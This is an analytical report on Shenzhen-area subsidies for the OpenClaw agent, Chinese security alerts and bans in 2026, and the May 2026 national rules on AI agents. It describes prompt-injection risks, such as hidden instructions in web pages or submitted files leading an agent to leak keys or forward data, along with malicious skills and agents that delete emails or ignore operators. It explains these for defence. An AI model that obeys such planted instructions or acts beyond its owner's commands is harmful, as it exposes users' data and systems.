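A firm responding to these packages would install an agent, spend money on it and keep the invoices. It would also have a reason to choose OpenClaw, which Longgang's voucher named, even if another product suited it better. The effect on security is less clear. The voucher covers a share of the whole project, so it probably makes some precautions cheaper. A firm that buys a separate 10,000-yuan computer for its agent pays 6,000 yuan if the district accepts the expense. The lobster box may also help by keeping the agent off the owner's main computer, although running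 an agent on a storage device full of company files is risky.

Other precautions are inconvenient and produce no invoice. A firm gets slower work and no extra subsidy if it makes its agent ask permission before every command, denies it access to the customer database, or spends an afternoon reading a skill's code before installing it. Updates are also likely to be neglected, because a platform that earns its subsidy by installing OpenClaw has less reason to return six months later and repair an old copy.

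OpenClaw does not limit its rounds of work by default, so a careful owner would set a cap. Subsidies for computing and model fees give owners less reason to do so, because the district pays part of the model bill.

Longgang's general AI programme gives some idea of how officials would have checked claims. Under its 2025 payment rules, the Longgang District government reimburses companies for computing they bought in the previous year, based on contracts, invoices and proof of delivery. If claims exceed the budget, officials cut every payment proportionally. These documents are good evidence that a purchase took place, but they don't show which permissions the buyer gave the software.

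Larger projects are examined more closely. The Longgang District government's *2026年深圳市龙岗区场景应用揭榜项目扶持申报指南* (2026) describes a robot scheme, opened for applications that year, in which one company sets a task and another supplies the technology. The first company receives between 500,000 and 2 million yuan after the finished project passes inspection. The supplier receives up to 3 million yuan, 40% at the start and the rest after inspection. The guide's listed criteria include innovation, results and value as a demonstration, but not security, though an inspector already on site could check an agent's permissions with little extra work.

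When several companies asked for higher limits on subsidies for robots and smart devices, the Longgang District government replied that the payments were meant to encourage first use, not to cover large costs. That is a reasonable way to spend public money, but first-time users are also the most likely to keep the default settings, and OpenClaw's defaults are permissive.

### Futian's "government lobster"

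In the same week, another Shenzhen district, Futian, began using OpenClaw in its own administration. It had introduced "AI digital employees" based on DeepSeek's model in 2025, and over the weekend of 7 March 2026 it launched a new version built on DinTal Claw, a local adaptation of OpenClaw. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes two of its tasks. When a business applies to change its health permit, the agent downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives staff an opinion within minutes. Applicants used to wait up to a working day. The agent also sorts public complaints and looks for their causes, which used to take employees up to a month.

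These figures come from the district and its supplier, and they compare unlike things. An official still has to read the agent's opinion and decide, so the applicant's wait will not shrink to a few minutes. Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist of the company that built the system, said it runs securely on the government's external network and relies on existing cloud security. Network defences make it harder for outsiders to reach the agent directly, but they do not protect against prompt injection, because the agent reads files that members of the public send in, and an applicant could hide an instruction in any of them.

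If the agent only advises, human review limits the damage from a successful attack on the permit system, because an official might catch the bad recommendation. Any further harm would depend on which other records the agent can open, and neither Futian nor the company has said what those are.

Even so, Futian took more care with its own agent than Longgang asked of the firms it offered to subsidise. A district has good reason to be careful with its own agent, because residents blame the district when it fails. In the earlier model, k is higher when the government is the user.

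By August, Longgang had its own city-management agent, Long Xiao'er, which draws on government records, video feeds and online public opinion. *龙岗"AI实验场"* (Yan, 2026), a report for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, describes how the agent can send a robot dog to ask street vendors to move on. An agent that can act on the street with a local government's authority could do more harm than one that drafts an opinion on a health permit.

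### What became of the drafts

Longgang appears never to have adopted the OpenClaw draft, at least under that name. No final text has surfaced. The district government's list of special funds for the year, *龙岗区2026年区级财政专项资金清单目录* (2026), has a line for general AI support but none for OpenClaw or one-person companies. The robot scheme's guide cites the revised general AI measures, which Longgang had adopted by then, as its legal basis. There is no published total for OpenClaw vouchers, so it is possible that no firm received one.

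The district may not have needed the OpenClaw draft, because the February revision of the general measures already offered to cover half of firms' spending on model services, including deployment and development, up to 2 million yuan a year. If the adopted version kept that clause, a firm with a 1.5 million yuan contract could claim 750,000, more than the OpenClaw voucher would have paid. Unlike the OpenClaw draft, the clause requires the model to have passed national registration or a third-party evaluation. That requirement excludes some models, but it does not make the agent around an approved model any safer.

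After public comment, Longgang accepted a request to support open-source projects for models and agents, which brought its general measures a little closer to the OpenClaw draft. It rejected a proposal to reward leading companies with up to 5 million yuan for bringing in firms from other cities, citing a Party decision that orders local governments to regulate investment promotion and forbids unlawful incentives. The central campaign against subsidy competition had therefore begun to affect what the district would put in writing, although the district still subsidised AI.

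Longgang kept subsidizing agents, but with smaller and less specific support. *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训* (Shenzhen Special Zone Daily, 2026) reports that in June the district recruited 40 people for a free seven-day course on starting a one-person company. Participants would build agents on ByteDance's Coze platform, and the article does not mention OpenClaw. Those who then set up a business in the district could get two months of free lodging, the same period as in the March draft, and a 5,000 yuan voucher for making hardware prototypes.

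In September the district also gave companies its own agent, Long Aiqi, which explains government policies and connects firms with officials. Each company could also have up to 1 billion free tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. *又一龙搭子投入使用，龙岗将AI全面嵌入企业服务体系* (Yan, 2026) quotes an official who valued that allowance at about 10,000 yuan. The pool of 100 billion tokens could cover the full allowance for only 100 companies, in a district with some 30,000 industrial firms. At the official's price, the pool was worth about 1 million yuan, half of what a single firm could have claimed each year under the March voucher. By contrast, Longgang's vouchers for robots had already paid out more than 10 million yuan.

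Longgang remained ambitious even after scaling back its promises. Guangdong province backed the district as a trial zone for AI and robots in late September. *龙岗建设省级AI实验区，两年后将落地千个智能应用标杆场景* (Yan, 2026) reports that Longgang now wants over 90% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2028, two years before the State Council's 2030 target for the same level. Longgang's plan lists security as a backstop for the new uses but includes no published conditions for participating firms.

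It is unclear whether Wuxi, Changshu and Hefei adopted their drafts, and therefore whether Wuxi's least-privilege rule ever applied to anyone.

### From lobsters to one-person companies

Elsewhere, support also ended up going to one-person companies and AI in general, partly a return to an older policy. Shenzhen's plan for one-person companies took effect on 1 January 2026 and aims for more than ten dedicated communities by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026). Wuhan announced support of up to 5 million yuan on 13 February, more than three weeks before Longgang's draft, according to GMT8 Press' *Wuhan* (2026). In March, local officials added a fashionable program to a policy they were already pursuing. Guangdong's provincial planners issued a three-year plan for one-person companies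 on 16 March, according to *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026).

Qianhai kept OpenClaw, but as one item on a platform that also connects founders to several language models, with a free trial of up to three months. The Qianhai Authority gives more weight to the ordinary problems of a new business, offering subsidised rental housing for up to three people per team, a shared pool of computing power, and partial compensation for banks that lose money on loans to the teams. It also gives founders access to foreign research and data through the international internet, which China normally restricts.

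Bao'an District, in western Shenzhen, adopted its measures on 11 June. *深圳市宝安区推动人工智能赋能产业创新发展的若干措施* (Bao'an District Government, 2026) promises "certain support" after a review to recipients including operators of one-person-company communities, and limits the total to the district's annual budget. It does not mention OpenClaw or specify any amounts. The vague terms make it harder for neighbouring districts to outbid Bao'an and let officials change their plans more easily, but they also make the support less useful to founders deciding whether to move there.

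Shanghai had begun with a developer competition in March. By August its Jiading district was promoting one-person companies through an innovation centre that supplies offices, technical help and business contacts. The district government's *AI-powered one-person companies take off in Jiading* (2026) describes a founder who rents out robots and reports about 1 million yuan in monthly revenue, half of it profit. The founder has more than 20 robots and almost no full-time staff. The district chose this encouraging case for publicity, and the company moved in late in 2025, before the lobster craze. The centre had worked with nearly 20 such projects since April, and about five companies were based there.

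The policy has since reached neighbourhood level. On 9 November the Daling neighbourhood in Longhua opened a service centre for one-person companies. *大岭社区OPC服务中心揭牌* (Longhua News, 2026) describes it as a place to register a business, get help with accounts and subsidy applications, and use a shared desk. Staff also help founders find orders through local e-commerce companies, and these customers may matter more to a first-time founder than a free AI agent.

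Beijing joined late and with more caution. In March, Cheng described the capital as setting boundaries more than promoting agents. On 23 July, two months after the national opinions on agents, the city published ten measures that do both, according to *北京专门为智能体开发布会* (Huxiu, 2026). Districts with the means may issue vouchers for tokens and agent services, and the city plans to control agents' permissions and act regularly against abuse. It also wants providers to charge for the value of the work instead of the tokens consumed. If subsidies followed the same principle, a firm would gain nothing from an agent that used many tokens but achieved little.

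## The security alerts and bans of February to April 2026

While districts were drafting their packages, central bodies issued six warnings and guides about OpenClaw between 5 February and 22 March 2026. None carried a penalty or told private firms or individuals to stop using the program. Government offices, state-owned companies and banks faced tighter restrictions through internal notices, which are known mainly from people who spoke anonymously to reporters.

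### The sequence

The first alert came from the industry ministry, which warned on 5 February that OpenClaw could expose systems to cyberattacks and data leaks if users kept the default settings or configured it badly, according to Reuters' *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* (2026). Longgang's officials had time to take the warning into account before they published their draft 30 days later, but the draft has no security condition.

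In early March an account affiliated with the National Administration of State Secrets Protection urged government agencies to use extreme caution with OpenClaw. Downloads from Chinese internet addresses were rising fast, and the software's Chinese documentation had drawn more views since January than any other non-English version, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026). Four formal warnings followed on four consecutive days.

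| Date | Issuer | Audience | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT | All users | Default or poor settings invite attacks and leaks |
| 10 March | CNCERT | Institutions and individuals | Default security is weak; control network access and plugins |
| 11 March | NVDB | Offices, software teams, personal users, financial traders | "Six dos and six don'ts" |
| 12 March | National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center | Industrial firms | Keep OpenClaw away from the networks that run machines |
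| 13 March | National Network and Information Security Information Center, under the Ministry of Public Security | All users | Five kinds of risk, with counts of exposed copies |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China | Individuals, firms, cloud providers, developers | Separate advice for each group |

The advice overlapped heavily, but the warning to industrial firms also covered physical risks. 国家工业信息安全发展研究中心 (2026), the industrial security centre in the table, said an agent on a factory operator's workstation could ignore the operator, send wrong commands and stop a production line or damage equipment. It advised firms, in principle, not to give OpenClaw system-level permissions, and never to connect it directly to industrial control networks. At about the same time, Changshu was offering to pay 30% of the cost of agent projects that served manufacturers.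 Many of those projects would only have handled paperwork, but Changshu's conditions did not exclude agents used on the factory floor.

The guide of 22 March was the broadest. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that it told individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. It also asked cloud providers to assess their security, strengthen the basic protection of their servers and check their supply chains. Putting pressure on providers was sensible because one provider's settings can affect thousands of customers. Wuxi's draft had already taken a similar approach with its least-privilege clause.

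### The risks and the precautions

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the various attacks on OpenClaw all happen because untrusted material enters the system and gradually gains influence over parts with higher privileges. Most of the official precautions either keep such material out or limit what the agent can do once the material is in.

The simplest problem is that OpenClaw's gateway takes commands through a network port, and if that port is open to the internet without a login, anyone who finds it can give the agent orders. In its alert, published in full by Huanqiu, the public security centre stated that OpenClaw accepts connections from any address by default and does not require remote users to log in. But in January, *OpenClaw in the Wild*, an analysis by the internet-scanning company Censys, had reported that the program accepted connections only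 from the user's own machine by default, and that most exposed copies still required an access token.

Both may have been right, because the centre may have described an outdated version, or copies that cloud platforms had set up for remote access. A Chinese university's notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, attributes the open default to older versions. The software also changed fast. *After the Party* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's growth, counts 68,858 recorded changes to its code by 15 July, more than 250 a day.

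Whatever OpenClaw's default settings, the advice was to run it on a local address, require a strong login, and use an encrypted connection for remote access. The NVDB told users to check regularly for exposed copies and take them offline at once. *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, shows users how to check the port and recommends an access token of at least 32 random characters.

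Closing the port does not fix flaws in the program itself. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker obtain the access token, and with it full control, because OpenClaw connected to an address supplied in a link without asking the user. Updating fixes flaws like this, and it was the first item on the NVDB's list. Users had to keep updating, however. Li and colleagues report that trackers logged nine new security entries between 18 and 21 March, a week after the NVDB published its advice.

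Hidden instructions are harder to guard against. CNCERT warned that an attacker could place invisible commands in a web page and trick OpenClaw into revealing the system keys stored on the user's device. The NVDB advised users not to visit unfamiliar sites or let the agent read untrusted documents, but this is difficult when they use it to read email and search the web. A more practical defense is to run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps it away from the owner's files, and to require human approval before it sends data. These measures limit what an attacker can steal, though they do not prevent the attack.

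An agent can also do damage without an attacker. CNCERT warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand a request and delete important emails. The NVDB recommended a second confirmation before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. The university notice adds that such mistakes are especially common with small or old language models, so a founder who uses one to save money takes on more of this risk.

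The public security centre found malicious code in 336 of the 3,016 ClawHub skills it analysed, or 11.1% (the alert gives 10.8%). It advised users to get skills through official channels and review what they do. The NVDB told users to read a skill's code before installing it, and to refuse any skill that asks them to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password.

This advice has two weaknesses. The centre found the bad skills on ClawHub, which is the official channel. It also reported that 2.9% of skills fetch instructions from an outside server while they run, so an author can change what a skill does after the user has checked it. Few founders of one-person companies could review the code, so limiting the agent's permissions is probably more useful for them.

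Many people paid strangers to install the program. *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026), an article in a Guiyang newspaper, reported that a home visit cost 500 yuan and that some users had already paid 199 yuan to have the program removed. According to CFR, one Beijing programmer's installation business grew to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks. An installer with access to a customer's computer can leave malware on it or copy the keys to paid services. The university notice warned against untrusted installers, and the NVDB told users to download the program only from official sources. Longgang's free "lobster service zones" might have been safer than a stranger from a resale site, although the draft set no standard for how the platforms should configure the program.

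The university also warned of "sky-high bills", because OpenClaw periodically contacts its language model even when the user is doing nothing. The NVDB and the public security centre did not mention this risk.

### Who could not use OpenClaw

The main evidence for a ban is a Bloomberg report, which The Star published as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees could not install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use, and several organisations had to report existing installations for checks and possible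 removal.

All of these sources were anonymous, and Bloomberg's report does not name the body that issued the notices. The industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned enterprises did not immediately reply to Bloomberg's questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026). The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* overstates the evidence, since some of the notices allowed use with approval.

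Other reporting offers some support. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) cites banking professionals who told the Chinese financial outlet Yicai that internal bank networks strictly restricted agents such as OpenClaw. Banks could have imposed these limits themselves, so this does not confirm an order from the authorities. The limits did not cover the whole financial industry, as some brokerages were trying OpenClaw for organising data, writing reports and automating research.

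Futian launched its "government lobster" over the weekend of 7 March, at about the time the notices were circulating. The launch is compatible with the notices if they mainly targeted staff who installed the program on their own. A supplier built Futian's system for the district, and a rule requiring prior approval would have allowed it.

Universities were divided. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences published a checklist for safer use, and another university's notice discouraged staff and students from installing OpenClaw on their main work devices, but neither banned it. Peking University's network office lists an OpenClaw lecture and a sharing session in its March bulletin. AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent* reports bans at several institutions, but the site is a job board and a weak source. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's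 *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* cites Hong Kong's privacy commissioner and tells users to treat OpenClaw's risks with serious caution.

The stricter treatment of state bodies makes sense because a government bears more of the loss from its own AI agents and can restrict its staff's use of them by instruction. The central government would have needed a binding rule to impose the same restrictions on private firms.

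### What the counts can show

Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison that isolates the effect of the alerts in China. Many counts of OpenClaw exist, but they come from different scanners that measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Worldwide | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Second to the United States |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | More than any other country |
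| 13 March | Public security centre | Over 200,000 | About 23,000 |
| Mid-March | SecurityScorecard | Not given | 85,000 |
| March | Public watchboard | Over 250,000 | Not given |
| By June | Public watchboard | 605,904 | 345,097 |

The two Chinese figures for March differ by a factor of almost four, although both supposedly count active copies. If an alert had persuaded a third of Chinese users to remove the program, the resulting drop would have been smaller than this gap between scanners.

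Some of the differences come from the unit of counting. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Definitions of exposure also vary. Penligent, a security company, distinguishes between a gateway that merely responds to the network, a control panel without strong access controls, and a copy with a known flaw.

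The program's name changes also caused a problem, because Censys searched for control pages with the two older names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, but not OpenClaw. In a separate scan for copies with one particular flaw, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that only 8.8% used the name OpenClaw. Leaving out that name probably mattered little in January, but the same search would have missed more copies each week as new users arrived.

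All the scanners miss copies that cannot be reached from the internet, so the number of installed copies is unknown. Users can hide a copy behind an encrypted tunnel, as Censys points out, and an ordinary office network usually hides the machines inside it. In the scan for one flaw, 98.6% of the copies found ran on cloud or hosting services. The counts therefore provide little information about law firms or factories that install OpenClaw on their own computers, the case that worried the NVDB most in its advice for offices.

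The figures suggest that the first alert did not stop the growth in exposed copies of OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard's count passed 135,000 later in February, after the industry ministry's warning. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the number kept rising because new users were arriving faster than existing ones secured their copies. Usually the number of exposed machines falls after a scan reveals a problem, because owners fix their systems. These totals are worldwide, however, so the warning might still have slowed growth in China.

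The public watchboard of exposed AI agents provides the best comparison for the March alerts. *250,000 AI Agent Instances Exposed on the Internet* (2026), a blog post, reports the board's March total. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* reports a later total more than twice as large, with 57% of the listed copies in China. The posts appear to describe the same board, but both are weak evidence because neither explains its method, and the later one promotes a commercial service for running agents securely.

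If the trend is real, it counts against the idea that the alerts had a strong restraining effect or taught people to use OpenClaw safely. Closing the port was among the most basic precautions, and users who did so would have dropped off the list. SecurityScorecard refreshes its data every 15 minutes, so it could probably resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing weekly counts for China and a few other countries.

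Published figures suggest that the share of vulnerable copies fell after February, but the drop may not be real. SecurityScorecard found that 35.4% of the copies it saw in February were vulnerable to attacks that let an outsider run commands on the machine. Li and colleagues reported in August that more than 500,000 copies were exposed to the internet and more than 15,000 of them, or about 3%, were directly exploitable. But according to Penligent, SecurityScorecard had already counted about 15,200 vulnerable copies in February, so the August paper may have combined that older count with a newer total.

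### Losses and penalties

The security bodies could count flaws much more easily than losses. The public security centre listed 258 disclosed vulnerabilities, including 12 critical ones among the latest 82, but did not give the number of victims or the cost. CNCERT said improper use had already caused serious security risks, which is different from saying it had caused serious damage.

Reported harms in China were mostly small or second-hand. According to CFR, users calling themselves "lobster victims" complained that agents deleted documents and disobeyed orders. Liao and Chen repeat a developer's story about a friend who exposed a browser through a remote desktop while writing code with OpenClaw. A few days later, fraudulent charges nearly maxed out the friend's credit card. The cause was the remote desktop, which the friend might have left open while using any other coding tool.

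The OECD's incident monitor, which collects news reports of harm from AI, classed the Chinese warnings of March as a "hazard" because nobody had yet reported a specific harm. But the AI-written summary in the same entry, *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026), refers to data leaks and fraud that had already happened. A later entry, *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026), records unexpected bills and academic papers with invented references.

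In one of the best-documented failures, the security company Qihoo 360 accidentally included a private encryption key in the installation package for 360 Security Claw, its assistant based on OpenClaw. Attackers could have used the key to intercept users' communications, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026). Users who chose Qihoo 360's version for safety took on a risk that the original OpenClaw did not have.

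No penalty for an OpenClaw deployment has surfaced, though existing law would support one. Conventus Law's *The Criminal Law Risks of Raising Crayfish* says that an installer who plants a backdoor could face up to seven years in prison, and that illegally controlling 20 computers is enough for the offence, but it cites no actual case. Investigations can take many months, so the lack of cases in the spring is weak evidence that nobody broke the law. Still, a firm deciding whether to follow the advice had no example of punishment to consider.

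The security bodies therefore had good evidence that OpenClaw was easy to attack, but almost none on how often attacks succeeded or how much damage they did.

### Restraint or a manual

Trivium China read the alerts as Beijing trying to dampen the craze. The notices to banks and agencies support that view. The market for uninstallation does too, though news coverage of the risks may have driven that market as much as the official warnings did. CFR took nearly the opposite view. Under the heading "Writing a diffusion manual", it treated the official guidance as instructions that helped people adopt the technology.

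The NVDB's advice fits CFR's reading better. It explains how to use OpenClaw in an office, a software team, a home and a trading firm, with precautions for each. The NVDB did not name the agent providers and security firms that helped write the advice. It did not list cloud companies as a group of contributors, but some, such as Tencent, also offered agents and could have taken part as agent providers.

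These firms knew the software well, but they also sold hosted or protected versions of it, which users frightened by the risks of installing OpenClaw themselves might well pay for. However, the NVDB also told users to avoid third-party *jingxiang*, a word that can mean either a copy on another download site or the ready-made system image that a cloud platform installs with one click. Read broadly, the advice would rule out much of what Chinese cloud firms were selling, and agent providers are unlikely to have agreed to that.

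Other parts of the state kept promoting the program. On 11 March, the day of the NVDB's list, a national computing platform offered each user 10 million free tokens for OpenClaw, according to Caixin. Tencent had launched a range of OpenClaw products on 10 March, the day of CNCERT's alert. In Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology, Qi's *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (2026) mentions both the dangers and the support from Hefei and Shenzhen without taking a side. On 14 April, a month after the main alerts, China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) still described a surge.

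The state probably wanted restraint in its own offices and careful adoption elsewhere. But separate machines, approval steps and code reviews all take time and money, and a small firm that took all the recommended safeguards seriously might have decided against using agents. The online marketplace Tmall reported a 40% rise in computer sales in March as people bought dedicated machines for their agents, according to CFR. This is consistent with the official advice, although the trend may have begun before it.

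The NVDB was willing to recommend removing a program, as it did in its July alert on Claude Code, reported by China Economic Review. It accused Claude Code of secretly sending out users' data, while OpenClaw's main problems were insecure settings and too much access. Still, in March the NVDB could have advised ordinary users to remove OpenClaw until its developers had fixed the worst flaws, but it chose to explain how to run the program instead.

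## The national rules on agents from May 2026

On 8 May 2026 CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued their Implementation Opinions on AI agents, China's first national policy on agents as a category. The document does not mention OpenClaw. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it has 38 numbered items. Ten cover security and governance, nineteen describe where to use agents, and nine cover technology, standards and building an industry.

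The agencies define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own. This is broad enough to cover OpenClaw, a phone assistant that orders dinner and a program that schedules factory work. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed the risks as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The official called the Opinions a concrete step in carrying out AI Plus and repeated the AI Plus target of over 70% adoption by 2027.

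### Who decides, the user or the agent

In item 6 the agencies divide an agent's decisions into three classes. Only the user may make some decisions, others need the user's authorisation, and the agent may make the rest by itself. Even when the agent decides by itself, the user keeps the right to know what it is doing and the final say over it.

The agencies do not explain how to assign decisions to these classes, so developers have to guess. A developer might reasonably let an email assistant sort the inbox on its own, require it to ask before sending a reply, and leave payments to the owner.

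The authorisation requirement is the most useful of the three against prompt injection. A hidden instruction in an email might lead the model to try to forward a customer list, but the attack fails if the owner has to approve the message and notices the strange recipient. However, an owner who has to approve fifty actions a day will soon stop reading them. The NVDB had recommended a similar confirmation step in March.

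The wording of item 6 allows a loose or a strict reading of authorisation. By default, OpenClaw runs commands for a single trusted user without asking, and its developers could argue that the owner agreed to this by installing it. A stricter regulator could require consent for each type of action, or for every action. A firm that had to follow the strict reading would need to change OpenClaw's default settings.

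The user's final say also means little when an action is irreversible. A user cannot take back an email that a competitor has already read, for example. Agents should therefore have to ask before doing anything users cannot undo.

### The two tiers

Under Item 11, how strictly the authorities should regulate an agent depends on where people use it and how much harm it could do. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator decide which uses to permit. They can require companies to file their agents with the authorities, put them through tests and recall faulty ones. For daily entertainment and office work, which the agencies treat as lower-risk, they rely on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, and on platform rules and industry self-regulation.

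The agencies do not list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects the heaviest checks in fields such as finance, healthcare, government services, the courts, transport and energy. Item 3 partly supports this by backing mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Those examples do not include finance, but the agencies did not present them as a complete list.

Recalls will be difficult for software like OpenClaw because it is free, and thousands of people have downloaded it and modified it on their own machines. A carmaker knows which cars it sold, and a cloud platform can repair every copy it hosts, but no one can track or repair all of these modified copies.

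Sorting agents by sector can also misjudge their risk. A law firm that runs OpenClaw on its main office computer exposes every client file to a program that can execute any command, yet its agent would normally fall into the lighter tier because it does office work. A program that can only score loan applications would probably face the stricter tier. The agencies made "potential impacts" a criterion alongside the type of use, so regulators could move the law firm's agent up. An agent's permissions would be a better guide to its risk, and Wuxi's draft rule on least privilege had already taken that approach.

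### Promotion and restraint in one text

The nineteen uses fall into five groups: two in scientific research, five in industry, three in consumer services, four in public welfare and five in government work. They range from pest diagnosis on farms to evidence review in courts. Item 29 covers agents that help officials process applications, which Futian's "government lobster" had been doing since March.

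Several of these uses are in tension with the security items. In item 28 the agencies encourage content platforms to build agents for emotional counselling, but in item 5 they warn about emotional dependence among minors and the elderly. They also want companies and universities to contribute to open-source agent projects, but in item 9 they call for tighter control of extension tools, which would include the skills that made OpenClaw both useful and dangerous.

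The rules handle the tension between promoting agents and keeping them secure mainly by setting the order in which uses are introduced. The Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, uses the phrase 先易后难, meaning "easy first, difficult later". A bank that followed this principle would let an agent flag suspicious card payments before involving it in lending decisions. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". That is a fair description for office software but less so for sensitive sectors, where regulators would choose the permitted uses first.

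The joint signatures probably matter more than any single item. In March, Longgang could cite AI Plus while the warnings came from other parts of the state. Since May, the national policy that a district would cite on agents in factories also contains the security items, and a cyberspace official who wants to discourage agents has to take into account that CAC itself signed the document listing the nineteen uses.

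The central government has also taken much harder action on agents. Just over two weeks before the Opinions, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes this as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive.

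### What the Opinions leave open

The Opinions contain no effective date and no penalty. Commentators sometimes say they took effect on 15 July 2026, but that is when a separate set of measures on humanlike AI took effect. The two are easy to confuse because CAC, the NDRC and MIIT signed both, and because two of China's best-known chatbots dropped a feature called "agents" on that day. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the Opinions "guidelines", which describes their legal force well.

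Regulators still have to issue texts that name the sensitive sectors, specify what a filing must contain and set out the tests. Item 5 refers to ethics review, for which ten departments had already issued trial measures on 2 April. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes those measures as turning abstract principles into steps that someone can carry out and check.

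The agencies also did not settle who pays when an agent causes damage. In item 13 they want platforms to define the rights and responsibilities of suppliers and users through platform rules and user agreements. A platform that writes its own agreement has a reason to put as much responsibility as possible on the user. Item 14 adds a voluntary credit-rating scheme that could lower companies' ratings for hiding defects or false advertising, but a careless company can decline to join.

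The Opinions assign no duties to provinces, cities or districts. The section on implementation names the three central agencies and "relevant authorities". The agencies did not mention subsidies for agents or any consequence for a government that pays for an insecure one.

The rules also did not specify which level of "cyberspace authorities" would run the stricter tier. This could matter a great deal, because a county cyberspace office like the one Zhang and colleagues studied depends on local leaders for its budget and promotions. It would struggle to refuse a hospital agent that the county government had paid for. Companies register generative AI models with CAC through its provincial offices, and a similar process for agents would make the reviewers more independent of the district that wants the project.

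### A rule with a penalty

CAC and the two other agencies that later signed the Opinions issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Humanlike AI Interactive Services* on 10 April 2026, together with the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in China. AI companions are the obvious example.

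Companies that provide AI companion and emotional interaction services may not encourage emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions. They may not offer virtual relatives or partners to minors, and they must step in when a user shows extreme distress or faces a large financial loss. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also lists safety assessments as a duty. A company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if there is harm, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

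ByteDance and Alibaba both acted by the deadline, announcing that the agent functions of their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, would close on 15 July. Users had built many custom agents on such platforms, each with a role and a long-term memory. Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University told Science and Technology Daily (2026) that these features can create lasting emotional interaction and make users feel they are talking to a real person.

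ByteDance gave "product function adjustment" as its reason and did not mention the measures. The evidence linking the closures to the measures is their timing and what experts told the newspaper, but two competitors closing the same feature on the day a rule about it took effect is unlikely to be a coincidence. The rule may also have sped up a change the companies already wanted. Doubao's more ambitious agent, which operates other companies' apps on a phone, reached the market later that summer.

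The platforms withdrew the whole function, although the measures did not require them to. Sang noted that the rule excludes customer service, study aids and work assistants because they do not involve sustained emotional interaction. Harmless study helpers were presumably removed along with the virtual girlfriends. The fines were too small to worry companies of this size, and the maximum is a tenth of what one firm could have claimed each year under Longgang's voucher. The cost of checking a huge number of user-made characters and the risk of a public dispute with CAC were probably more important.

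Legal uncertainty may also have encouraged caution. Dong and Wang (2026), in a Chinese law article, argue that the measures do not make clear whom they regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. The provider of a custom agent could be the company that trained the model, the platform that hosts the agent or the user who wrote the character. A platform that cannot tell which duties are its own may find it safer to remove the product.

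The episode suggests that even a modest penalty with a fixed date can change products in China quickly, and by more than the rule requires. The agencies may have had this in mind when they left penalties out of the Opinions, since a similar overreaction by makers of office agents would have made the 70% target harder to reach.

### Standards, a pact and phones

By the end of June, China had published seven national standards on how agents connect to one another. Their subjects include identity codes, how agents describe and discover each other, and how they call tools (People's Daily Online, 2026). An identity code works like an ID number. It lets a bank's system, for example, identify which agent is contacting it and who is responsible for that agent.

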